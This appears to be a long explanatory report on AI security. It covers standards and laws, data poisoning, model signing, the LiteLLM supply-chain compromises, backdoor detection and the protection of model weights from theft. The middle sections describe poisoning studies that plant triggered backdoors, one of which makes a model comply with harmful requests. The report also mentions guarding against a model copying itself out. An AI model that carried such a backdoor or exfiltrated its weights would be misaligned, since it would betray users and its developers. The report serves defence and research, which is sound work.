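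If the hospital also leaves insiders out of its threat model because all employees have signed confidentiality agreements, the fourth requirement disappears and any employee can read any log. The second requirement also becomes less effective, because an employee who can change the address on file can redirect a patient's mail. A hospital that planned for insiders would want a second person to confirm each change, but this hospital has no reason to add that rule.

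Because the assistant is a possible insider, the records system has to enforce the first requirement by refusing the assistant access to every record except the relevant one. If the hospital relied on instructing the assistant to open only that record, the requirement would fail whenever the assistant did not follow the instruction.

Leaving insiders out of the threat model would also affect testing, because testers would try to break in from outside and might never check what a clerk with a valid password can read.

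## What do standards and laws require?

Standards and laws limit an organization's freedom to decide which threats its security must address. Without them, a hospital that writes its own threat model can leave out insiders without anyone objecting. A standard lists provisions that an outsider can use to assess a system, but following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A law binds developers whether they agree or not. In AI security, the most detailed texts are mostly voluntary, and the binding ones tend to be vague about how much protection is enough.

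### The 2023 guidelines

NCSC and CISA issued their guidelines in November 2023 with agencies from 16 other countries. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the contributors. The guidelines divide a system's life into four stages:

- **Secure design:** train staff, model the threats, and weigh security when choosing a model.
- **Secure development:** check suppliers, track assets, document data and models, and manage "technical debt" (shortcuts that save time now but cost more later).
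- **Secure deployment:** protect the infrastructure and the model, prepare for incidents, and release only after security testing.
- **Secure operation and maintenance:** monitor inputs and behaviour, manage updates and share lessons.

The agencies also want the provider of each component to take responsibility for the security of users further down the supply chain, because a company that builds a product on someone else's model usually can't see enough of the model to judge its risks. If the provider cannot remove a risk, it should tell those users about it and advise them on using the component safely.

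The guidelines describe what a well-run team does, in sentences such as "You apply good infrastructure security principles". This makes them easy to read, but it also makes compliance hard to audit, because they rarely separate essential practices from desirable ones.

### ETSI's European standard

ETSI made that separation in EN 304 223, which it first published as a technical specification in April 2025 and adopted as a European standard in December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. EN 304 223 covers AI systems in general, including generative AI, but is not meant for academics whose systems will never be deployed.

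The influence of the 2023 guidelines is obvious. Several headings are almost identical, and four of the five phases match the earlier stages. The fifth is end of life, when an organisation retires a model or passes it to someone else. The standard has thirteen principles:

| Phase | Principle | Mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats | Developers, operators, data custodians |
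| Design | 2. Design for security as well as performance | Developers, operators |
| Design | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | Developers, operators |
| Design | 4. Enable human responsibility | Developers, operators |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | Developers, operators, data custodians |
| Development | 6. Secure the infrastructure | Developers, operators |
| Development | 7. Secure the supply chain | Developers, operators, data custodians |
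| Development | 8. Document data, models and prompts | Developers |
| Development | 9. Test and evaluate | Developers, operators |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with users and others affected | Not specified, but mostly operators |
| Maintenance | 11. Provide updates and patches | Developers, operators |
| Maintenance | 12. Monitor behaviour | Developers, operators |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | Developers, operators |

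Developers create or adapt a model or system. Operators put it into service or maintain it, and data custodians control who may use the data and keep it intact. One organisation can have several roles. A hospital that adapts a model and runs it on its own server is both developer and operator, so it can't blame a supplier for a weakness it introduced. End-users have almost no duties beyond helping to protect sensitive data.

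Within each principle, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. An organisation can conform to the standard without following any of the recommendations. Of the standard's 72 numbered provisions, 49 contain at least one "shall" and 23 contain only "should".

Six of the mandatory provisions show how specific the standard is:

- **Permissions (5.1.2-6):** developers and operators give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and assess the risk of granting them.
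- **Unsolved threats (5.1.3-2):** if developers cannot resolve a threat, they tell operators, who tell end-users.
- **API access (5.2.2-2):** a developer that offers outsiders an API (an interface through which programs query the model) applies controls against attacks through it, for example a limit on the rate of queries.
- **Retesting (5.2.3-3):** developers and operators rerun evaluations on any released model they intend to use.
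- **Published hashes (5.2.4-1.2):** developers release cryptographic hashes of the model components they share, so that recipients can check them.
- **Logging (5.4.2-1):** operators log system and user actions to support compliance, investigations and repairs.

The provision on permissions is strong because it limits what an attacker can do after taking control of a system. The hospital assistant in the earlier example would conform only if the records system denied it access to files it did not need. An engineer can test this by asking for another patient's record.

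ETSI requires only hashes, which give weaker protection than the signature check described earlier. NCSC and CISA mention signatures as well as hashes.

Under the logging provision, operators "shall" keep logs but only "should" analyse them, so a company could record an intrusion, fail to read the logs, and still conform. Similarly, developers must test a system before release, but using independent testers is only a recommendation. A separate ETSI document, TS 104 216, explains how to assess conformity.

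### NIST's profile and overlays

NIST is adapting two of its existing frameworks for AI instead of writing a new standard. The first is the Cybersecurity Framework, a list of security outcomes that an organisation can use to structure its work. A "community profile" applies the framework to a group with shared concerns, and NIST has already written profiles for manufacturing, finance and telecommunications.

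*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary draft by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (December 2025), has three focus areas: securing the components of AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI. Only the first is about protecting AI systems. An organisation that uses no AI may still need the third, because its attackers may use AI.

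The draft Cyber AI Profile is far from final. After the comment period closed on 30 January 2026, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* that participants had brought up the profile's stability over time and the need for consistent AI terms. NIST had planned to release the next version, an "initial public draft", during 2026. In mid-November, its *Cyber AI Profile* page still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments".

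The other framework is Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of more than 1,000 security and privacy controls, not all of which any one system needs. An overlay selects the controls that matter for one kind of system, adjusts them where necessary and explains how to apply them. For example, the catalogue already has a control on least privilege, and an overlay for agents could explain how it applies to the tools an agent may use.

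NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* project plans overlays for five cases: generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and developers. By late October 2026 it had released a concept paper and an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay, neither of which is a complete overlay that a security team could adopt.

The underlying frameworks and the 2025 edition of the attack taxonomy are final. The ten practices on incidents that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 are also complete, though voluntary. The overlays could eventually have more force than the profile because federal agencies have to use the 800-53 catalogue for their own systems and could pass its AI overlays on to suppliers through contracts.

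### The change from "AI" to "SI"

The project pages have new names because of an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the order replaces the term "artificial intelligence", and federal agencies now write "super intelligence", or SI, instead. NIST renamed the overlays on 20 October, changing the project's abbreviation from COSAiS to COSIS, but did not alter documents it had already issued, so anyone looking for the drafts may need to search for both terms.

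President Trump's order gives "super intelligence" (SI) the definition that US law already gives AI, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, so in federal use the term does not mean a machine more intelligent than people. The order exempts existing rules, contracts and grants. The president's science adviser received 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. Until Congress acts on one, a spam filter that counted as AI also counts as SI, and the order does not require anyone to secure it better.

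*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that, on the day of the signing, the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. Developers' binding security duties come mainly from the European Union and US states.

### The EU's duties for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act sets separate rules for AI systems and for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The strictest rules for models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning their abilities could cause serious harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

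*Article 55* requires providers of these models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

The European Commission enforces Article 55 through its AI Office. It could not fine providers during the first year, but since August 2026 it has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

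The Act does not define "adequate". Much of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter requires the companies that sign it to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

Signatories to that chapter begin by setting a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop. The goal must cover at least outside attackers who do not work for a state, and insiders. They then adopt measures to meet it. For weights they have not released, the code expects them to:

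- keep track of every stored copy
- prevent copying to devices they do not manage
- encrypt the weights in storage and in transit
- restrict which people and programs can reach them
- screen people with access, and guard against a model that tries to copy itself out
- have outside experts review the security.

A signatory may substitute another measure that achieves the same objective. The code also exempts any model less capable than one with publicly downloadable weights, because a thief would gain little beyond what is already freely available.

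Signing the code helps a company show that it complies, but does not create a "presumption of conformity", under which regulators assume that a company complies unless someone shows otherwise. Only a harmonised standard can do that, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. A harmonised standard is one that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request and the EU publishes in its Official Journal. The Commission has not yet requested one for general-purpose models. A provider that refuses to sign the code must still meet Article 55 and show by other means that its protection is adequate.

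### The EU's delayed duties for high-risk systems

Article 15 applies to "high-risk" AI systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples such as safety components in transport and software that scores exams, sorts job applications or decides who gets a loan. Article 15 would therefore cover the bank's lending model discussed earlier.

Article 15 covers accidents and attacks in separate paragraphs. The fourth paragraph requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and suggests backups. The fifth requires them to resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Where appropriate, providers need measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality.

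*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that both adversarial and non-adversarial causes can act through the model, its inputs or its training data. A bank whose lending model misbehaves may therefore not know at first which paragraph of the Act it has failed to meet. The Act's reference to unauthorised third parties also fits an intruder better than a paying customer who misuses the system.

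These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

The delay was partly because the standards were late. The Commission asked for them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research. The rest, including the one on cybersecurity, were still in development. A company can follow ETSI's standard in the meantime, but doing so creates no presumption that the company complies with the Act.

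### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main security duty falls on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that covers several risks and describes how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

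The law does not set a minimum level of protection. A company could be in breach if it provides less security than it promised, but it might comply by promising little and keeping its word. Publication lets customers, employees and journalists notice weak promises, although companies may withhold details that would help an attacker.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. That definition is too narrow to give early warning, because a thief may spend months preparing to use a stolen model. California's attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company in the group.

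New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers the security of unreleased model weights, and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers.

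### What applies in December 2026

| Text | Status | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC and CISA guidelines | Final, voluntary | Nobody |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Final, voluntary | Customers, if they put it in a contract |
| NIST profile | Preliminary draft | Nobody |
| NIST overlays | Concept paper and one outline | Nobody |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force, with fines since August 2026 | European Commission |
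| EU code of practice | Final, voluntary to sign | European Commission, when it assesses compliance with Article 55 |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Delayed to December 2027 and August 2028 | National authorities |
| California SB 53 | In force | State attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | State attorney general and the new oversight office |

The security duties in force under these laws therefore fall on a few companies with very large models. A small company that sells a CV-sorting tool in Europe has until December 2027 to meet Article 15, but the General Data Protection Regulation already requires it to secure applicants' personal data.

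### How three texts treat model weights

Suppose a developer encrypts the stored weights of its most capable model, but 40 employees can get a decrypted copy and only ten of them need it for their work. The 2023 guidelines, the European standard and the AI Act are all relevant here, but none sets a maximum number of people who can have access.

NCSC and CISA recommend access controls on models but let developers decide how strong the protection should be, based on their use case and threat model. A developer whose threat model omits insiders may see nothing wrong with giving 40 people access.

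Under a mandatory ETSI provision, developers "shall put proportionate protections in place" where training data or weights could be confidential. The provision does not specify what the protections should be proportionate to. If it means the developer's own losses, it ignores harm to everyone else, as does the G7's comparison with trade secrets. An assessor could also cite the separate requirement for least privilege in development environments, which gives a clearer reason to remove the 30 unnecessary accounts.

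The AI Act mentions weights in Recital 115, an introductory passage, but not in Article 55. Recitals are not binding by themselves, but courts can use them to interpret the law. The European Commission's *Recital 115* page lists accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and theft among the dangers to consider, and suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and datasets. The recital links this protection to systemic risk, so the Commission has good grounds for considering harm to the public when it decides what protection is adequate. The developer would find its 40 accounts hardest to defend if it had signed the code of practice, which calls for planning for insider threats and restricting access.

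The three texts require security that is "appropriate", "proportionate" or "adequate", and a developer could meet all three requirements without stating whether its defences would stop a foreign intelligence service. The code comes closest to requiring such a statement, since signatories must name the attackers they plan for, but its minimum list of attackers does not include states. The SL5 standard, by contrast, starts from the threat posed by the most capable states.

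### Paperwork or a common baseline?

Companies often complain that rules like these produce documents instead of security. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) criticizes the AI Act as a whole for overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems. Raposo calls the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real" because they gave Brussels more time without removing the underlying problem.

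This complaint is partly true of security. Many provisions of the European standard require a policy, an inventory, a plan or a record, and a company can produce any of these without making an attack harder. The standard has no lighter version for small companies. A firm with ten employees that assigns its only security engineer to documentation for two months loses two months of security fixes. SB 53 has a similar weakness, because a developer can comply by accurately describing mediocre protection.

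But some of the paperwork helps defenders during an attack. A team without an inventory may not know that an old copy of the weights is on a forgotten server, and a team without a record of its data sources cannot check a report of data poisoning.

The main reasons for a common baseline are that it helps buyers assess suppliers and makes competition fairer. A hospital cannot inspect a supplier's training pipeline, but it can require compliance with EN 304 223 in a contract and ask for evidence. The standard requires organisations to investigate external providers and recommends that they check whether those providers follow it. If customers or regulators enforce the baseline, it also protects careful suppliers from being undercut by rivals that spend less on security.

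NIST's profile is voluntary, but KPMG (2026) suggests that regulators and others may use it as a benchmark for diligence in cybersecurity. After a breach, a company that ignored the profile could then have to explain why. This gives developers a reason to pay attention to the drafts, though it may also encourage them to collect documents for a future lawsuit.

There is little evidence yet of how well these texts prevent attacks. The European standard is a year old, and Article 15 has not started to apply. The baseline will probably help most with ordinary failures, such as excessive permissions or untested models from unknown sources, because many organisations still make these mistakes and the remedies are known. It does much less to protect weights that a state might try to steal, since a developer can meet every mandatory provision in the European standard and still be unprepared for that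 attacker.

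## How are training data, models and pipelines protected against tampering?

Tampering can happen at any point from data collection to the answer a user reads. Ordinary software security protects much of this process well. Training data is the weakest part because developers collect far more text than anyone can read.

### Where an attacker could alter a model

Developers of large language models start with text scraped from the public web. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a common training dataset.

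Many image datasets consist of links, so what a developer downloads may differ from what the curators saw. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that an attacker could exploit this to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned images, for roughly $60.

After this first stage, called pretraining, the developer fine-tunes the model by training it further on example conversations and people's ratings of its answers. Outside contractors often supply this data, and an attacker could become one of them. Researchers have planted backdoors by poisoning the ratings, but Souly and colleagues note that the feasibility of attacking fine-tuning data in practice has been studied less than that of poisoning web pages.

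Many organisations skip most of this work by downloading a base model, which may contain a backdoor. They also install software libraries, which run with the same permissions as the program that uses them, so a malicious library in a training program could change the data or the weights, or steal passwords. Finished weights are also exposed to tampering in storage and in transit.

The system instructions come last and are the easiest part to change. They are usually a short text, and anyone who can edit it can alter the model's behaviour for every user without touching the weights. An operator can easily protect them by keeping an approved copy, requiring a second person to confirm each edit, and having the server compare hashes before it loads the text.

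### How few poisoned documents are enough

Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough to poison a model. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns), on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

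The researchers chose a harmless target behaviour, in which the model writes gibberish after a particular trigger phrase and behaves normally otherwise. They measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is improbable. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger phrase meant the text was noticeably degraded.

With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The larger models saw much more clean text, but it did not protect them:

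| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | Backdoor worked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | Yes |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | Yes |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | Yes |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | Yes |

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Their backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

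Because the number of documents needed to poison a model stayed constant, a larger training set doesn't offer the protection developers might have expected. If an attacker had to poison 0.1% of the text, as one earlier study assumed, poisoning the largest model in the experiment would take 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the average length used. A model trained on ten times as much text would require ten times as many documents. If 250 are enough for both models, the attacker needs no more documents for the larger dataset and has more places to put them.

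It also makes spot checks nearly useless. If all documents were that average length, the largest dataset would contain about 155 million of them, and a reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1.6% chance of seeing any of the 250.

However, the study does not show that 250 documents could plant a dangerous behaviour in a leading model. Its largest model was small by current standards, and gibberish is simple to learn. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same point about a backdoor that sends out private data. The researchers also did not test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive realistic safety training. In a related experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor.

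The attacker must also get the documents into the dataset. Anthropic considers this the main obstacle, and argues that poisoning somewhat favours defenders because they can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has committed to a method.

### What later studies add

Two studies from 2026 give conflicting evidence on whether larger models are more vulnerable. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) extends the attack to agents and reports that its success rate rose steadily as models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The planted behaviour was still a fixed piece of text, so the result does not cover attacks that adapt to the system they target. Nobody has tested whether the trend holds at the scale of commercial models.

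*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examined material inserted into public discussions to make a model favour one entity, such as a person or product, over another. When 0.1% of the training text was poisoned, a model with 65 million parameters chose the favoured entity 73.9% of the time, compared with 55.3% for a clean model. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, removed more of this effect in larger models, leaving about 40% of it in the smallest model and less than 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

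These findings may be compatible. Instruction tuning gives a model many chances to unlearn a general preference, but it may never include a backdoor's trigger, and so may leave the backdoor intact. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that general damage to a model's quality depends on both scale and how far training has progressed. A single number of documents therefore cannot describe every kind of poisoning.

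### Tracing and screening data

The first defence is a record of where each item came from and when the developer collected it, which ETSI's standard partly requires. The record should include a hash of the content. If a dataset consists of links, a developer can then compare each downloaded image with the curators' hash and discard any that have changed. SciPy's *From Model to Trust* (2025) describes extending model signing to datasets, which would let a recipient check an entire collection in this way.

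A hash cannot protect against a page that was already poisoned when the curators first saw it, so developers also need to screen the content. The most demanding proposal is the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which targets RAND's highest security level. It would keep all outside data in an isolated staging area until automated detection and human review were complete.

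The draft calls robust detection of adversarial content "an open research problem" and describes the best available measures as insufficient against sophisticated adversaries. Human review cannot make up for this in pretraining data, since people can read only a tiny fraction of it. Review is more realistic for fine-tuning sets, which may contain only thousands of examples.

### What a signature proves

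Signing is a more mature defence. Google (2023) proposed applying two existing software tools to machine learning models, Sigstore for handling signatures and the SLSA framework for recording how a file was built. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released version 1.0 of a signing tool that works with models of any format and size (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). OpenSSF notes that one team usually trains a base model and another deploys it, so the second team needs a way to check what it received.

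To verify a model, the user supplies the files, the signature and the expected signer's identity, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows. The identity is essential because anyone can sign a file, and a valid signature from an unknown account proves only that the account signed it.

A signature proves who published a model and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the model was sound when the publisher signed it.

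### File formats and bills of materials

Model files in Python's older "pickle" format can contain malicious code that runs when a program opens them. Newer formats such as safetensors hold only numbers and a description of their layout, so opening a file runs no code from it, but the numbers can still encode a backdoor.

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of every component in a product. A version for AI adds the base model, the datasets and the tools used in training, ideally with a hash of each. The list does not detect tampering, but once tampering is discovered, it makes affected products faster to find. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, an organisation with such a list can find out in seconds instead of hours whether a newly reported problem affects it. The list must include components that other components bring in, because many developers do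 not know they are using them.

### The LiteLLM compromises

LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets a program use more than 100 language model services through one interface. Attackers compromised it twice in 2026, and the second case shows the limits of signing.

In March, LiteLLM's build pipeline installed the latest version of Trivy, a security scanner, without checking its integrity, according to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*. Attackers who had already compromised Trivy used it to steal credentials, then published malicious versions of LiteLLM on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python software. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counted more than 119,000 downloads in about two and a half hours.

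One victim was Mercor, which supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Meta suspended its work with the company, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (The Next Web, 2026). These reports concern exposed rather than altered data, but they show that an attack on a free library can reach a company whose work goes into several leading models.

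LiteLLM then rebuilt its pipeline. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* lists isolated environments for tests and scans, a separate repository for releases, short-lived publishing credentials and signatures on its container images (packages that include everything needed to run the software). With separate environments, a compromised test tool should have no release credentials to steal.

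Even so, on 21 October the new pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, as LiteLLM put it. This happened because in May an employee had accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool. According to *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), the company removed the file and identified the key as needing revocation, but never revoked it. An attacker used the key to get into the tool and obtain an access token with an owner's rights over all of LiteLLM's code repositories.

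The malicious version stole credentials from the computers that installed it. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the security company Wiz estimated 49,000 downloads. Within hours, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen cloud accounts could reach, which is consistent with criminals running AI services at their victims' expense. As of late October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

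The main missing control was revoking the exposed key. Least privilege would also have helped, because an experimental tool did not need an owner's token. Until a few days earlier, releases had normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, but the company had relaxed this rule so that any two engineers could release a version. The attacker held two engineers' tokens, so they could both request and approve the release. Wang points out that anyone with an owner's token could have removed the stricter rule anyway.

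Checking the signature would not have warned a customer, because LiteLLM's own pipeline had produced it. In November the company stopped signing with a stored key, which leaves one less secret that could be stolen, but this change alone would not stop a hijacked pipeline from signing malware.

Users could have protected themselves better with a lock file, which records the exact versions and hashes of the libraries a program may install, so that new releases are not installed automatically. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations in March fetched whatever version was newest. It also recommends waiting, for example three days, before installing any new release. This would have avoided both attacks, since PyPI blocked the malicious versions within hours. Urgent security fixes need an exception, because delaying them leaves known vulnerabilities open.

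### Restoring a known good state

Recovery requires a version that the owner has good reason to trust. After the March attack, LiteLLM paused releases for a week while outside specialists helped examine its systems, and it rebuilt the pipeline from scratch, according to its *v1.83.0* release notes. It also published hashes of the earlier versions it had checked. Stolen passwords can still work after malicious software is removed, so the company told users affected in October to replace every credential the infected computer could reach.

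If someone has altered a stored model file, the operator reloads a signed copy and finds out how the intruder got in. The effects of poisoned training data are harder to undo. The developer has to return to a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training, from before the model saw the poisoned data. If that data was present from the start, no such checkpoint exists, and the developer must train the model again or try to remove the backdoor the data created.

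### How well backdoor detection works

Backdoor detectors do well on some test models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes a detector called BAIT that scored 0.98 on average, while the methods it was compared with averaged 0.61. The score is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. Roughly half the test models contained backdoors, and many had random sentences as triggers.

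An organisation that scans hundreds of downloaded models has a harder task. Most of the models are probably clean, so false alarms could outnumber correct detections even if the false alarm rate is low.

A scanner called Trigger-in-the-Haystack looks for backdoors by letting a suspect model write freely, which may reveal a trigger the model has memorised. This suits triggers that are fixed phrases, but not those that depend on meaning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea on a model whose backdoor responded to users obsessed with a fictional series. Of 512 texts the model produced, only one was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it.

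*ToxScreen* (2026) gives researchers a more demanding way to compare methods for recovering the triggers in poisoned models. It provides a set of models poisoned with different kinds of triggers and goals, and tests four methods on them. Some of these models also had side effects, such as unusual scores on truthfulness tests or less resistance to jailbreaks. These side effects could give a developer a reason to investigate further, though an accidental fault in training might also cause them.

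Attempts to remove backdoors have also had some success. *BackFlush* (2026) tested two removal methods on triggers that initially worked 95–99% of the time. The better method reduced this to less than 1% and largely preserved the model's language quality, while the other left triggers working 1–4% of the time and made the model noticeably worse. The triggers were typos, repeated words, phrases and patterns, so the results provide little evidence about removing a backdoor that responds to what a user means.

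## How are model weights protected against theft?

Someone who steals a model's weights can run their own copy of the model. Unlike tampering, theft doesn't damage the owner's model, so the owner may not notice it.

### Why a stolen model cannot be recalled

A developer that offers a model over the internet can filter requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies used a flaw in a data collection platform to get a key to several Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody had taken any weights, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

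If the contractors had copied the weights, they could have run the model on their own machines, where cancelling the key would have had no effect and the developer's filters and monitoring would not have applied. The copied model would still have had its trained refusals, but anyone who holds the weights can weaken those with further training.

According to RAND, a thief who has a model's weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture to run it, and the structure of the weights may reveal the architecture. In 2024 RAND estimated that the computing cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, while training GPT-4 had reportedly cost $78 million. RAND also noted that at least one leading model, and arguably a second, had already leaked beyond recovery. Finding one stolen copy doesn't help much, because the thief can make more.

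### RAND's nine categories and five levels

RAND sorted its 38 ways of stealing weights into nine categories:

| Category | Methods | What the attacker exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised code | 4 | Flaws in the developer's software |
| Existing credentials | 4 | Passwords and keys |
| Access control | 4 | Weaknesses in the system that checks who may enter |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Wrong settings, or copies with weaker protection |
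| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Machine learning software, or the model's own answers |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps, or signals that equipment leaks |
| Physical access | 7 | Buildings and devices |
| Supply chain | 3 | Suppliers' equipment, code or staff |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Employees, through bribery, extortion or planted recruits |

Physical access and human intelligence account for 12 of the 38 attack methods, so a company with flawless software could still lose its weights. RAND warns that strong security against one category of attack does not protect a developer from the others.

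The five security levels correspond to RAND's five classes of attacker. A developer at each level should withstand that class and all the weaker ones:

- SL1: amateurs. An average technology company already has roughly this much protection.
- SL2: professionals who make opportunistic attacks.
- SL3: crime syndicates and insiders.
- SL4: standard operations by leading state agencies.
- SL5: top-priority operations by the most capable states.

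RAND placed each control on this scale by identifying the weakest class of attacker likely to manage the attack that the control addresses. For example, if only states could realistically intercept the radio signals that computers leak, shielding against interception would first appear at SL4. RAND then adjusted the lists with experts, partly to add backup controls in case others fail.

The levels assume that a foreign government is trying to steal the weights secretly. A company would find its weights much harder to secure if its own country's intelligence services used state power against domestic organisations. The levels also rest on expert judgement, so a developer that follows the SL4 list has carefully chosen controls but no proof that they would stop a state agency.

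### Fewer copies, two people and approved software

Every additional copy of the weights gives a thief another opportunity to steal them. If each copy had an independent 1% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of losing at least one would be about 5% with five copies and about 40% with 50. In practice the risks are not independent, since one stolen administrator password may give access to several copies, but deleting unnecessary copies still reduces the risk.

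Most people who work with a model don't need to read its weights. They can use an interface that runs experiments and returns the results without giving them the file. Anthropic's published policy history (2026) includes plans from October 2024 for such research tools. Anthropic also planned to set out fake weights as decoys. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open a decoy, so any attempt to do so is a warning sign.

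Two-person authorisation prevents one employee from getting the weights alone, whether that employee is dishonest, under threat or the victim of a stolen password. It works only if the two approvals are independent, which they were not in the October attack on LiteLLM. Physical security keys make it harder for one attacker to supply both approvals, because nobody can copy them over the internet. They do not help if two employees collude, or if an approver accepts every request without reading it.

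Allowlisting, which lets computers run only approved software, blocks unknown malware however it arrives. Its weakness is that approved software may have flaws or, like LiteLLM, come from a compromised supplier.

### Encryption while the weights are in use

Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or on their way across a network. But a processor has to decrypt them to compute with them, and at that point the machine's administrator, or an intruder with the same rights, may be able to read them from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by having the hardware refuse access even to the administrator. In outline, it works like this:

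1. The AI chip has a secret key of its own, which identifies it.
2. The chip signs a report on the software it is running. Engineers call this attestation.
3. The developer's key server checks the report against a list of approved software, and sends the chip a decryption key only if they match.
4. The chip decrypts the weights inside its own protected memory, and encrypts data again before the rest of the machine can read it.

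The draft SL5 standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, identified several security gaps in the chips on sale in March 2026. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory protection depends on a secure area in the machine's main processor, so the AI chip cannot protect the weights by itself. Commercial threat models also exclude physical attacks on the hardware.

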